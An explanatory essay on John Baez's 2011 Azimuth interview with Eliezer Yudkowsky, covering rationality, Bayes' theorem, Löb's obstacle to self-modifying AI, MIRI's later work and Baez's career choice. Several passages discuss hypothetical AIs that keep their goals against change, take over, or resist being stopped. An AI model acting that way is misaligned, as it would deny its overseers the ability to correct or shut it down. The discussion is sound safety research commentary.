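# John Baez's 2011 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI risk

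## Why did John Baez interview Eliezer Yudkowsky, and what did they say about rationality?

In March 2011 the mathematician John Baez published a three-part interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build an artificial intelligence that could improve itself and stay safe for humanity. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit he had co-founded for this purpose, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The interview ran on Baez's blog Azimuth, as Weeks 311 to 313 of his series This Week's Finds. Week 311 covers Yudkowsky's goals and his case for working on AI. Week 312 covers rationality and how a machine could rewrite itself without going wrong. In Week 313, Baez and Yudkowsky discuss whether someone who wants to help the world should work on AI or on the environment.

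Baez had a personal stake in that last question. He had taught at the University of California, Riverside, since 1989 and worked in two very abstract fields. One was quantum gravity, the attempt to fit Einstein's theory of gravity together with quantum mechanics. The other was n-category theory, a branch of mathematics about things, the processes that turn one thing into another, the processes that turn one process into another, and so on. He had already left quantum gravity once. In 2002, as Baez recalled in *Interview on Physics Forums* (2016), he and two colleagues ran supercomputer calculations on the most popular theory of the type he studied, and the results were dramatically different from what people had hoped. One of the colleagues was Greg Egan, better known as a science fiction novelist, who later joined the argument over the Yudkowsky interview. Baez did not want to end up an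 old man who still didn't know whether his work had been worthwhile, so he moved to n-categories.

By December 2008 Baez was restless again. In *Science and the Environment*, he wondered whether a mathematical physicist could do anything about the ecological crisis that a biologist or a politician couldn't do better. He was asking about marginal contribution, the difference one more person makes to a cause given what others already do. For n-categories the answer was discouraging, since other people were advancing the subject and, he thought, doing it better than he could. In *Going to Singapore*, Baez (2010) announced a year's leave at the Centre for Quantum Technologies and a drastic shift towards something more practical. He admitted that he had no idea how quantum technologies would fit with his urge to help save the planet. On 30 July he invited readers to a new blog. In *Azimuth*, Baez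 (2010) wrote that the blog's long-term aim was to be a focal point for mathematicians and physicists interested in ecological issues, and he promised interviews with scientists who were thinking hard about the future.

Baez published the interviews in *This Week's Finds*, which he had started in 1993 as a column on mathematical physics. In August 2010, after 300 issues, he widened its subject and shortened its title.

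The conversation with Yudkowsky took place that autumn, according to Baez's comments in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* (2011), a thread on LessWrong, the rationality community site Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. When a reader there supposed that Baez had listened politely and gone back to his daily pursuits, Baez answered that he had quit those pursuits the summer before, that he was interviewing people "to help figure out my new life", and that Yudkowsky had influenced the outcome. But Azimuth had already been running for some months with ecology as its theme, so Baez had some idea of his new direction before they spoke.

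He also wanted to help different communities of intelligent people talk to each other about threats. In another LessWrong thread, *John Baez Interview with astrophysicist Gregory Benford* (2011), which appeared just before Week 311, he complained that these communities disagree about which threats matter most and don't talk enough to settle even the facts. He had also been curious about AI and the singularity since about 1980, when he was at college.

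Yudkowsky came from well outside the academic world. He taught himself, and according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* he attended neither high school nor college. The Institute was tiny. A commenter in the Benford thread looked up its accounts for 2009 and found $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from a conference, with $95,550 paid to Yudkowsky. (Yudkowsky later explained that a payroll error had pushed an extra month's salary into that year.)

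### The singularity, in several versions

Baez opened Week 311 with a short history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about how technology kept accelerating and seemed to be heading for a "singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Seven years later I. J. Good, a mathematician in Britain, proposed that if machines could improve themselves, the improved machines would be better at making improvements, and they might quickly become far more intelligent than people. Good called this an intelligence explosion. LessWrong commenters call it "foom".

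The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea of the singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983. He thought that greater-than-human intelligence would make the future impossible to understand, and said that a novelist who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Ten years later he predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come around 2045 and described it as a period of change so fast and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life.

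These are different claims, and Yudkowsky was annoyed when people treated them as one. In an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog (2007), he had sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder version.

- Accelerating change, Kurzweil's school, starts from the observation that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The bolder version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can forecast the arrival of new technologies with fair precision.
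- The event horizon is Vinge's. Minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from anything we know. In the bolder version nobody can predict that future at all, for the same reason that you can't say where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you play as well as Deep Blue.
- The intelligence explosion is Good's school and Yudkowsky's own. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The bolder version holds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

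Whether Good's loop produces an explosion depends on whether each improvement leads to more than one other. If each leads to 1.1 others, the fiftieth round contains about 107 improvements for every one in the first. If each leads to 0.9, the chain ends after about ten improvements in total. The loop exists in both cases, so an argument for an explosion also needs a reason to think that the number stays above one for long enough.

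Yudkowsky noted that the modest claims support each other, while the bold ones contradict each other. Predicting 2099 by extending today's curves contradicts Vinge, who thinks such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up to the pace of transistors once machines do the thinking.

Baez added a fourth school, which he thought was more popular than the others: people who dismiss the whole idea. He said most of them had never thought seriously about it, though a few had worked out objections. He also mentioned people who think a singularity is possible and want to prevent it. Baez was kinder to the doubters than Yudkowsky was in his 2007 essay, where the fourth entry parodies someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article and decides that it's all geek religion.

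Yudkowsky saw the explosion above all as a danger. The first machine to go through it could destroy everything people value, unless its goals were good for people and stayed that way as it changed itself. He called a machine that meets this condition Friendly AI. The danger is an existential risk, one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Baez used the word "singularitarians" for people who take these ideas to heart. He liked best that they care about the future and expect it to be very unlike the present. It distressed him that they did their serious thinking among themselves, as did environmentalists and people on both sides of the argument over global warming. He thought each group grew more confident of its assumptions than an outsider would find reasonable, and that its members noticed every other group's cognitive defects but missed their own.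 This doesn't show which group is right, but it is a good reason for an environmentalist to spend three instalments on Yudkowsky.

### From AI to teaching people to think

Baez had thought of Yudkowsky as someone who worked on AI. He had recently been reading LessWrong and had begun to think that Yudkowsky was trying to gather a community of people who wanted to become more rational, so he asked him what the goal was now.

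Yudkowsky said his goal had not changed. He wanted intelligent life that originated with humans to survive, thrive and keep its values, and he still thought self-improving AI was the best means. But this was a lot for one person, and he had spent several years failing to get others involved, so he went back to basics. He joked that saving the world through AI research cannot compete for support with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience first learns a few ideas. These are scope insensitivity (our feelings barely grow as the number of lives at stake grows), the affect heuristic (we judge an option by the emotion it stirs), and comparing causes by what one more unit of effort would achieve in each.

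Yudkowsky told Baez that the Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began to explain such basics. He gave no figures. The claim may well be true, but a popular website would probably bring in supporters whether or not its lessons made anybody more rational.

Yudkowsky had already decided that AI mattered most, and he taught people to reason partly so that they would come to agree. This plan is somewhat awkward, because when Baez asked for the key principles of good thinking, Yudkowsky picked out a warning about conclusions that come before the reasoning.

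Yudkowsky gave the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs indicate, imperfectly, whether a box holds a diamond. An honest inquirer lists the signs on a sheet of paper, adds up the evidence as well as he can, and writes at the bottom that Box A has, say, a 37% chance of holding the diamond. A clever salesman hired by the owner of Box A instead starts at the bottom of the sheet, writes that Box A contains the diamond, and then fills the lines above with every argument he can think of. Yudkowsky's point is that the salesman's bottom line was right or wrong from the moment he wrote it, because the arguments he adds afterward don't change where the diamond is. Yudkowsky called this procedure rationalization, a word he thought far too flattering, like calling lying "truthization".

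Bayes' theorem puts numbers on this. It is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and Baez derived it for his readers in two lines. The probability that A and B are both true equals P(A|B) × P(B), where P(A|B) means the probability of A given B. It also equals P(B|A) × P(A). Set the two equal, divide, and the result is

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be in either box, so the prior probability for Box A is 50%. Box A has a blue stamp, and blue stamps appear on 30% of boxes with diamonds and 50% of empty ones. The chance of finding the stamp is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40, so an honest inquirer lowers the probability that Box A holds the diamond to 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5%. He then notices a scratch on the lid. Scratches appear on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 20% of empty ones, regardless of stamp. Using the same calculation,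 starting from 37.5%, he raises the probability to about 64%.

The salesman would have written "Box A" whether or not the diamond was there. Because the probability of his conclusion is 100% in either case, Bayes' theorem gives a buyer who reads only the bottom line no reason to change an initial estimate of 50%.

The arguments the salesman writes above his conclusion can still be useful. He may cite real signs, and a buyer who knows how salesmen work can learn from them. If a clever man paid to find every point in Box A's favour comes up with two feeble ones, that counts against Box A. The example is mainly a warning about one's own thinking, not a reason to ignore advocates. Yudkowsky said that how well you do in the real world depends on whatever process in your brain picks the side you argue for, and that your only chance to be rational comes while you are still choosing. By that test,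 how Yudkowsky came to favour AI research matters far more than how ingeniously he defended it in 2010, and the same goes for Baez and the environment.

### Whether rationality has a simple core

Baez asked whether rationality came down to a few principles or a long list of tips. Yudkowsky said it depends on the question. If the question is what people are trying to do when they try to be rational, large parts of the answer are short and mathematical. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising beliefs, a method called Solomonoff induction gives the beliefs to start from, and the expected utility formula gives the rule for acting on them.

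A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a buyer gains 50 units of utility if he pays for Box A and finds the diamond, and loses 50 if he finds nothing. If the diamond has a 37.5% chance of being in the box, buying the box has an expected utility of 0.375 × 50 − 0.625 × 50 = −12.5, so he should keep his money. At 64%, the expected utility is about +14, so he should buy.

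Choosing a prior is much harder for rival theories about the world than for two boxes that look alike. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the observed data and gives shorter programs more weight. In the standard version, each extra binary digit halves the weight, so a program ten digits longer starts with about a thousandth of the probability. This formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. Nobody can compute these weights, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Baez suggested pretending that we own a magic box that can identify them, which computer scientists call a halting oracle.

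Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, combined the three ingredients in AIXI, a formal design for an ideal agent. AIXI weights every hypothesis that a program could express by its simplicity, updates on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power. It also has a well-known flaw: its model of the world does not include itself, so it might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. This reminded Baez of a child with a pin and an electrical outlet, and he asked how a self-improving AI could learn anything really new without some fatal experiment.

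Making human beings more rational is a far messier problem, because people make complicated errors of many kinds and each needs its own fix. Yudkowsky guessed that the problem was only one or two orders of magnitude simpler than explaining how the brain works. His advice, which contained no equations, was to find the truth without flinching and to follow extra rules that guard against known failings such as shortsightedness. Baez saw one advantage in dealing with humans, because if you tell a person not to invent an answer when they don't have one, there is at least a small chance that they will understand the advice without a mathematical definition of any of it. But he also mentioned the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think themselves less biased than average, and joked that he was glad not to suffer from it.

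The distinction seems right, but it does not support the practical half of the project. The fact that simple equations describe an ideal reasoner is not evidence that learning the patches will make a reader reason better, and Yudkowsky did not offer Baez any test of whether it does.

Yudkowsky planned to devote much of a book, with the working title *The Art of Rationality*, to the patches. It would have 27 chapters of 5,000 to 10,000 words, for readers who could tolerate some multiplication and division, and he intended to rewrite his LessWrong posts from scratch for it. One LessWrong reader, who found the posts hard to get through in any order, was tempted to wait for the book. The ebook that came out in 2015, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, instead collected more than 300 of the posts themselves.

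## Why did Yudkowsky want to build a self-improving AI, and how would it stay safe?

Yudkowsky planned to return to AI once the book was finished. He told Baez he would probably need at least a year to study mathematics. Then he would work on decision theory (how an agent should choose) for systems that can rewrite themselves. After that he would implement the theory and run the AI, "at which point, if all goes well, we Win". Baez thought many readers would like the goal of a thriving humanity but recoil from the means, which sounded like building robots that take over the world. He asked for the steps in between.

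### From fast minds to Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky said that anyone hoping to create order should head for the most chaotic subject around, which for him was the study of intelligence. Human intelligence took us from clubs to spaceships and nuclear weapons, but nobody could make a computer do the same because science couldn't explain how this ability works.

People did know enough about the brain's hardware to see that it is far from the physical limits. By Yudkowsky's figures, neurons fire at most 200 times a second and send signals at up to 150 metres a second. A processor in 2010 ran at two or three billion cycles a second, more than ten million times faster, and light travels two million times faster than a nerve signal.

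Heat could still have been a problem. The brain uses about 20 watts, so a brain that ran a million times faster at the same energy per operation would need 20 megawatts. But Yudkowsky pointed out that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off about a million times more heat each time it fires than physics requires for an irreversible operation on one bit. So a machine could in principle run a million times faster than the brain without giving off more heat. He admitted that transistors were still much worse than neurons in this respect, so his argument was about what physics allows, not what anyone could build in 2010.

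Yudkowsky concluded that a mind could run at least a million times faster than ours, living through a year in 31 seconds and through all the time since ancient Greece in less than a day. The arithmetic is correct, since a year has about 31.6 million seconds and 2,500 years at that speed would take just under 22 hours.

A human mind at that speed would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people. Yudkowsky thought that better software would probably matter more than speed. Evolution produced the human mind by gradually modifying an ape, and he saw no reason to think that the first result was the best possible design. He dismissed the argument that intelligence is no match for a gun, since guns are themselves a product of intelligence.

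All this suggests that much more powerful minds are possible, but it doesn't show what they would do. Yudkowsky thought people were wrong to ask what "AIs" will do, as if AIs were a foreign tribe. He pictured an enormous space of possible minds, with every human mind inside one tiny dot. One reason to expect artificial minds to differ from ours, given in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), is that they would not share our evolutionary history. Yudkowsky wanted to understand intelligence well enough to pick out one of the rare minds in that space that would be good to build. We can't infer from this picture alone how likely a careless project is to produce a bad one, since engineers don't pick minds at random.

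A good mind must also stay good while it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky argued that it would, using Gandhi as an example. If Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he knows what it does, he will refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. Suppose his utility function subtracts one point for every death he causes, and the pill would reverse the sign and lead him to commit ten murders. After taking the pill, he would score that future at +10. But he has to choose before taking it, when he scores that future at −10 and refusing the pill at 0. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI that maximizes expected utility and is good enough at modifying itself will keep its utility function.

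By the same argument, a murderer would refuse a pill that would make him kind. When Week 311 came out, a LessWrong reader asked whether the Institute also had to work out which goals to give the AI. It did, because if the goals are permanent, a mistake in choosing them is permanent too. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was roughly that the AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more and thought better, but nobody had made this precise. Yudkowsky did tell Baez that a solution would preserve "whatever utility function it started with", so he didn't overstate the result, but his short plan for winning left out choosing the goals, which was half of the work.

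### Why a machine can't vouch for its own proofs

Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't turn the story about Gandhi into a formal argument. The existing mathematics of expected utility went into infinite loops when he applied it to an agent that rewrites the part of itself that does the rewriting. He also faced an obstacle in logic that Martin Löb had discovered in 1955.

Take a proof system S that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers, so S can express claims about its own proofs. Write □P for "S proves P". It would be reassuring if S could prove □P → P for every sentence P, in other words, that whatever S proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out:

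If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

So S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Paul Christiano and colleagues describe this limit in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

The proof starts by assuming that S proves □P → P. By a method of Kurt Gödel's, one can construct a sentence C that is equivalent to "if S proves C, then P". Working inside S, suppose that S proves C. Then S also proves that it proves C, because it can check the proof. Since C is equivalent to "if S proves C, then P", S proves that too, and so it proves P. By the starting assumption, P is then true. This shows that if S proves C, then P, which is just the sentence C. So S has now proved C, and P follows. If P is "0 = 1", a system that proved □P → P would be inconsistent.

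Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, showed how this affects a machine that may take a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that S proves A, but not that A is true, because that would require □A → A. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed.

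An easy patch is to let the machine act on "S proves A" as well as on A. Weaver showed that this fails when the machine needs to establish something about infinitely many cases. Let A(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof in S that 0 = 1". For each n, either A(n) is true and S can confirm it by a finite calculation, or S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). This reasoning can be carried out within S, so S proves that A(n) is provable in S for every n. If S could then conclude that A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

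An AI replacing itself with a better version faces the same difficulty. The new version will do many things that the old one can't foresee. The old version can confirm that its successor will act only after proving an action safe, but it still has to get from "my successor proved that this is safe" to "this is safe". Löb's theorem blocks that step if both versions reason in S, so the confirmation isn't enough, although a commenter on Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (2013) suggested that it should be. Yudkowsky told Baez that he didn't know how to build a self-modifying AI that wouldn't examine itself, decide that it couldn't trust anything its proof system proved, and delete that system.

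People accept such steps all the time. A mathematician uses a colleague's theorem without checking every line, and is occasionally wrong. The obstacle arises only because Yudkowsky wanted proof.

### Caution outside, proof inside

Baez also asked about a more ordinary danger, fatal experiments. People avoid many of these because they inherit, through genes and culture, knowledge that their ancestors gained through a good deal of blundering and death. Yudkowsky's best answer was that a self-improving AI could be "conservative externally and deterministic internally".

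Yudkowsky used "external conservatism" to mean that the AI needn't take the risks that people take. Humans evolved to compete, and anyone who stopped to double-check their calculations could lose food to a rival. People are also very overconfident. Yudkowsky cited a finding that fewer than half of students finish their papers by the date they were 99% sure they would meet. An AI that is unsure about an action can gather more information, or improve itself further and decide later. If it accidentally kills somebody, it should keep its goals and revise its beliefs about what kills people. The world can recover from such an error unless that single error destroys it.

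Waiting and double-checking is good advice for an AI without rivals, but an AI has much less time to do so if its makers fear that another company will finish first. Yudkowsky conceded that competition between AI companies could lead to a bad situation. He blamed the sinking of the Titanic on cost competition, which had eroded the safety margins built into earlier liners.

Errors inside the machine are worse, because an AI that accidentally changes its utility function will not want to change it back, any more than Gandhi would after taking the pill. If it makes a billion changes to its code, the risk per change has to be about one in 100 billion for a 99% chance that none of them damages its goals. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, and a test can miss a change of goals that shows up only later.

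So Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should prove each change correct before making it. Chip manufacturers sometimes prove a design correct when they can't alter it after the chip leaves the factory. Human engineers suggest lemmas (intermediate results in a proof), complex programs prove them, and a simple program checks the result. Yudkowsky said that AIs couldn't suggest the lemmas, because the number of possibilities explodes. He strongly suspected that a well-designed general AI would combine all these abilities. It could prove that it was still judging the consequences of its actions by the same utility function, but not that its actions in the world would turn out well.

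A commenter on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* was puzzled by the word "deterministic" and asked why it should prevent disasters that a program takes the same steps every time it gets the same input. Another commenter said that determinism makes tests reliable, since a program that passes once will pass again in the same circumstances. The first replied that the subject was proof, not testing, and that engineers routinely prove hardware correct even though it is massively non-deterministic inside. I think the first commenter had the better argument, because Yudkowsky's argument depends on hardware that works as specified and a proof for each change, and determinism is at most a convenience.

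Someone in the same thread made a better case for proof by citing a recent test of C compilers, the programs that translate C code into machine instructions. The testers found errors in every compiler, including CompCert, whose optimizer rests on machine-checked proofs. But CompCert's errors were in parts that its makers had not proved correct.

One of the first commenters on Azimuth brought up the tame foxes of Siberia, which Dmitry Belyaev and his successors had bred for friendliness to people since 1959. After some generations, the foxes behaved rather like dogs. Selection had made them friendly without any theory of foxes, so perhaps it could do the same for an AI. A LessWrong reader groaned at the comment and pointed to an essay by Yudkowsky against reasoning from surface analogies. The analogy has a serious weakness, since the breeders began with a social mammal and could judge only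 the behaviour they saw. Still, it turned out to be a better guide to how companies would make AI than the proof plan was.

### Nine people in a basement

If the mathematics had worked, a small private group would have run a machine that could take over the world. A LessWrong reader cited Yudkowsky's phrase "we Win" and his October 2009 remark that if he had the complete decision process, he would be coding it right now. The reader asked whether people weren't worried about unfriendly humans. One commenter replied that anyone with a concrete way to verify "the trustworthiness of nine people in a basement" should propose it, and that otherwise such worries only gave people an excuse to do nothing.

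One reader answered the challenge with six proposals and claimed to have thought of them in about a minute. They included accessible accounts, progress reports, a public roadmap, peer review by paid experts, and a plan for outside experts to examine any AI before the Institute ran it. Another reader objected that only the last of these addressed the fear of an evil AI. The others, this reader argued, would show whether the Institute spent its donations well, but a group that was 99% competent could do more harm than a hopeless one if it built an unfriendly AI a few years before anyone else. The same reader still preferred people in a basement who at least knew there was a problem to a team at IBM that didn't.

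Yudkowsky's plan is better suited to outside checking than these commenters noticed, because a stranger can verify a machine-checked proof without trusting its author. That would help address another critic's worry that Yudkowsky was more likely to convince himself he had proved his AI safe than to prove it. But the proof would show only that the AI keeps its utility function. Everyone else would still have to hope that the nine people who chose the function had chosen well.

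Yudkowsky didn't want to simply publish his results and leave the AI to others. His reason, given in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, was that he had never had much hope of approaching some random project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, with results that would make its AI safe. By 2013, he accepted that the work didn't necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement".

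### What became of the plan

In June 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Herreshoff was the "Marcello" in the interview, who once proved in thirty seconds a result that Yudkowsky failed to prove in an hour. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

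One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. The systems form a ladder with Peano arithmetic at the bottom, and each higher system adds the assumption that whatever the system below it proves is true. An AI on the hundredth rung can trust a successor on the ninety-ninth. After a hundred rewrites the AI is at the bottom and can't approve any more, even though it was supposed to keep growing more intelligent.

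Looser schemes have the opposite fault. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Soares described an agent that puts off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point. It doesn't press the button because it can prove that its next version will make sure the button gets pressed, and the next version reasons the same way.

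Weaver replaced truth with a weaker notion, "assertible", which means roughly that there is a perfect justification for the sentence. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and it stays consistent as long as the arithmetic it starts from is true. But it has no general rule for getting from "assertible" to "true", so a machine that uses it must be able to act on sentences that are merely assertible.

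The most ambitious result, *Logical Induction* (2016) by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, gave up certainty. It described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like market prices, set so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Such a reasoner can become quite confident in its own future beliefs without running into Löb's theorem. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and it covers what to believe, not which rewrites to approve. Researchers are still working on the logical problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way, and offers two that don't.

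By then AI had shifted from logic towards statistical learning, a change that Bill Hibbard had already credited for the field's recent successes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). MIRI's leaders also came to think they were running out of time. Soares put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at around 85% in his preface to a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky that MIRI published. In 2023 Yudkowsky called publicly for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful systems. He explained that he had not done so earlier because he assumed the idea had no popular support. In 2024 MIRI put policy and communication ahead of technical research.

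Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book keeps many of the ideas from Week 311, including the vast space of possible minds and the idea that a machine would defend whatever goals it has. But it reverses the advice, arguing that nobody should build a superhuman AI with anything like present methods and that governments should agree to stop anyone who tries.

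One of the technical barriers was that AIs couldn't suggest the lemmas for a difficult proof. Yudkowsky was right about this in 2010, but AIs can do it now. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. An AI that can do this could presumably prove a great many theorems about changes to a computer program.

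It could not prove that a change to Claude preserves Claude's goals. Claude is a neural network, a huge array of numbers that training adjusts until the output is good enough. Someone could prove that a chip multiplies those numbers correctly, but a theorem about goals needs a formal statement of the goals, and the network contains none. The developers do write down the scores they use in training. Those scores determine how the numbers change, but the network may end up pursuing something else. Better provers would not solve this problem or remove the limits set by Löb's theorem.

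An AI might one day design a different kind of successor, with its goals written in a form that allows proofs. Somebody would then have to decide what to prove. Yudkowsky told Baez that he expected 95% of the difficulty to be in figuring out which theorem was true and worth proving. Nobody has yet stated such a theorem for trained networks.

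## Should Baez have worked on AI instead of the environment?

Working out which theorem is worth proving is a job for a mathematician, and in 2010 Baez was looking for worthwhile work. He told Yudkowsky in Week 311 that he was trying to switch from pure mathematics to something quite different, but wasn't sure what, and "that's why I'm interviewing you!" In the same instalment Yudkowsky explained how he thought people should choose problems. In Week 313 he applied this to Baez and advised him against working on the environment.

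### Hamming's question

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to annoy his colleagues by asking them what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. Yudkowsky explained that working on an important problem doesn't give you an 80% chance of one more publication in the next three months. He said most people rule out such problems before comparing their options, then pick the most important one that won't embarrass them or hurt their careers. He also cited the economist Robin Hanson's cynical suggestion that academia mainly produces prestige, with knowledge as a by-product. If you join a crowd of eminent people working on a famous problem, you may add little to what they know, but you gain some of their prestige.

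Baez agreed that seeking prestige does harm, and described colleagues who write obscurely so that people will think they are clever. But he pointed out that tenure lets academics take large risks if they are brave enough, and that plenty of them do.

Yudkowsky advised looking for a problem with high impact, high variance, possible points of leverage and few other people working on it. He said that keeping goals stable in a self-improving AI had no realistic competitors on any three of these four criteria.

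Impact and the shortage of other people working on a problem matter to anyone who wants to make a difference, but it is less clear why they should want high variance. A 1% chance of saving a thousand lives has the same expected value as saving ten for certain, so someone who wants to save as many lives as possible on average has no reason to prefer the gamble. High variance may be a sign that cautious academics have stayed away, but in that case Yudkowsky was counting the shortage of people twice.

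Yudkowsky's argument was weakest on leverage. He thought people have their priorities backward when they avoid a problem because it is frightening and nobody else wants it. But people may also avoid a problem because nobody knows how to begin. Hamming himself said in a 1986 talk that time travel and antigravity were not important problems, however great the consequences, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. Yudkowsky had found an obstacle in Löb's theorem and hoped to get round it, which was more than anyone had for antigravity but still far from a method for making AI safe.

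### Species against universes

In Week 313 Yudkowsky compared two questions about the future. One is whether 95% or only 80% of existing species survive the 21st century. The other is whether the universe has an "interesting" history or a boring one, in which intelligent life goes extinct or the wrong sort of AI improves itself. In the passage that a reader quoted in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, he said it was just about impossible to trade off even a large probability of saving the extra species against a tiny probability of saving the interesting universe.

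Suppose Baez's work on the environment has probability p of saving the extra species, which are worth V. His work on AI has probability q of securing the interesting universe, worth W. Then AI is the better choice if qW is greater than pV. Let W be a trillion times V, let p be a very generous 10%, and let q be one in a billion. AI scores 1,000V and the environment scores 0.1V, so AI wins by ten thousand to one. (Baez doubted that expected utility was the right tool for such decisions at all, and he and Egan soon argued with Yudkowsky about it.)

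The reader who quoted the passage accepted it as stated but noticed an omission. Anything that affects human society, including global warming, has some influence on whether humanity survives. If so, work on the environment also has some probability r of securing the interesting universe, and its score becomes pV + rW. If r is one in ten billion, a tenth of q, the environment scores 100.1V and AI's lead falls from ten thousand to one to just under ten to one. If r equals q, the lead disappears. W now appears on both sides, so its size no longer decides the matter. The choice depends on whether a year of Baez's time would reduce existential risk more through AI or through the climate. Yudkowsky's comparison of species with universes doesn't settle that, and nobody had measured either probability.

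Another LessWrong reader argued that AI was still the greater danger. When fossil fuels run out, people will have to get over their distrust of nuclear power, and when farming suffers, they will have to accept genetically modified crops. But they can't adapt after a runaway AI has killed them. This is a good argument that AI is more dangerous than environmental problems if everything else goes reasonably well. It assumes that countries short of food or energy will build reactors and plant new crops rather than go to war.

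Yudkowsky's other argument was about marginal contribution. As Eric Jordan, a commenter on Azimuth, put it, millions of bright people already work for the environment, so Baez's contribution would matter less there than in a less crowded field. If each doubling of the number of people in a field brings the same amount of progress, the value of a newcomer is inversely proportional to the number already there. One person joining a field of ten would then add as much as 100,000 people joining a field of a million.

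That is an enormous advantage, but it assumes that the ten people know how to make progress. It also depends on how one defines a field. Very few people were trying to develop new mathematics for ecology and climate, as Baez was, so his field was nearly empty if defined that narrowly. AI would likewise look crowded if one counted everyone who worked on it, rather than only those who worried about its goals. It makes more sense to compare the particular jobs that Baez might have done.

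Baez could have helped without being good at AI. One LessWrong reader suggested that anyone who can't work on a problem directly could earn as much money as possible and donate it.

Another complaint was that "AI or environmentalism" was "just about the worst framing possible" for publicity. It asks people who already care about the future to give up one worry for another. Someone proposed that environmentalists should see unfriendly AI as "pollution with brains". The comparison works quite well for the economics, since a company that builds a dangerous AI keeps the profits while everyone shares the risk, as when a factory poisons a river. It works less well for the cleanup, because an AI could resist being stopped. The better slogan would not have helped Baez, who had only one working life and did have to choose between the two causes.

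### Baez's answer

Baez replied to all this with "Ably argued!" He told the LessWrong reader who assumed that nothing had changed that the interview had helped him decide not to do "environmentalism" in the customary sense. He thought it only made sense for him to do something new, and that it should involve mathematics, since he had spent 40 years getting good at it. He was a bit disappointed that so few people on Azimuth wanted to discuss whether his new work was worth doing.

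Yudkowsky changed Baez's mind about what to do for the environment, but not about AI. Baez used the argument about crowded fields to choose a job within the cause he already had.

Jordan asked Baez to respond properly, particularly to the claim that millions are already at work. Baez did so in *What To Do*, posted on Azimuth on 24 April 2011. He admitted that he would be happy to sit back and let everyone else deal with the world's problems, but the more he studied them, the less tenable this seemed, "especially since so many people are doing just that". This is a fair reply, because far more people can care about a problem than do anything useful about it.

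Baez thought the Azimuth Project was unconventional enough that, even if it failed, it would at least have been an attempt at something new. Its most visible part was his network theory, a step towards the mathematics he thought people would need to understand many kinds of complex systems. But he wasn't satisfied. He wrote that once you try to help the world instead of just having fun, it is very tricky to work out how best to do it.

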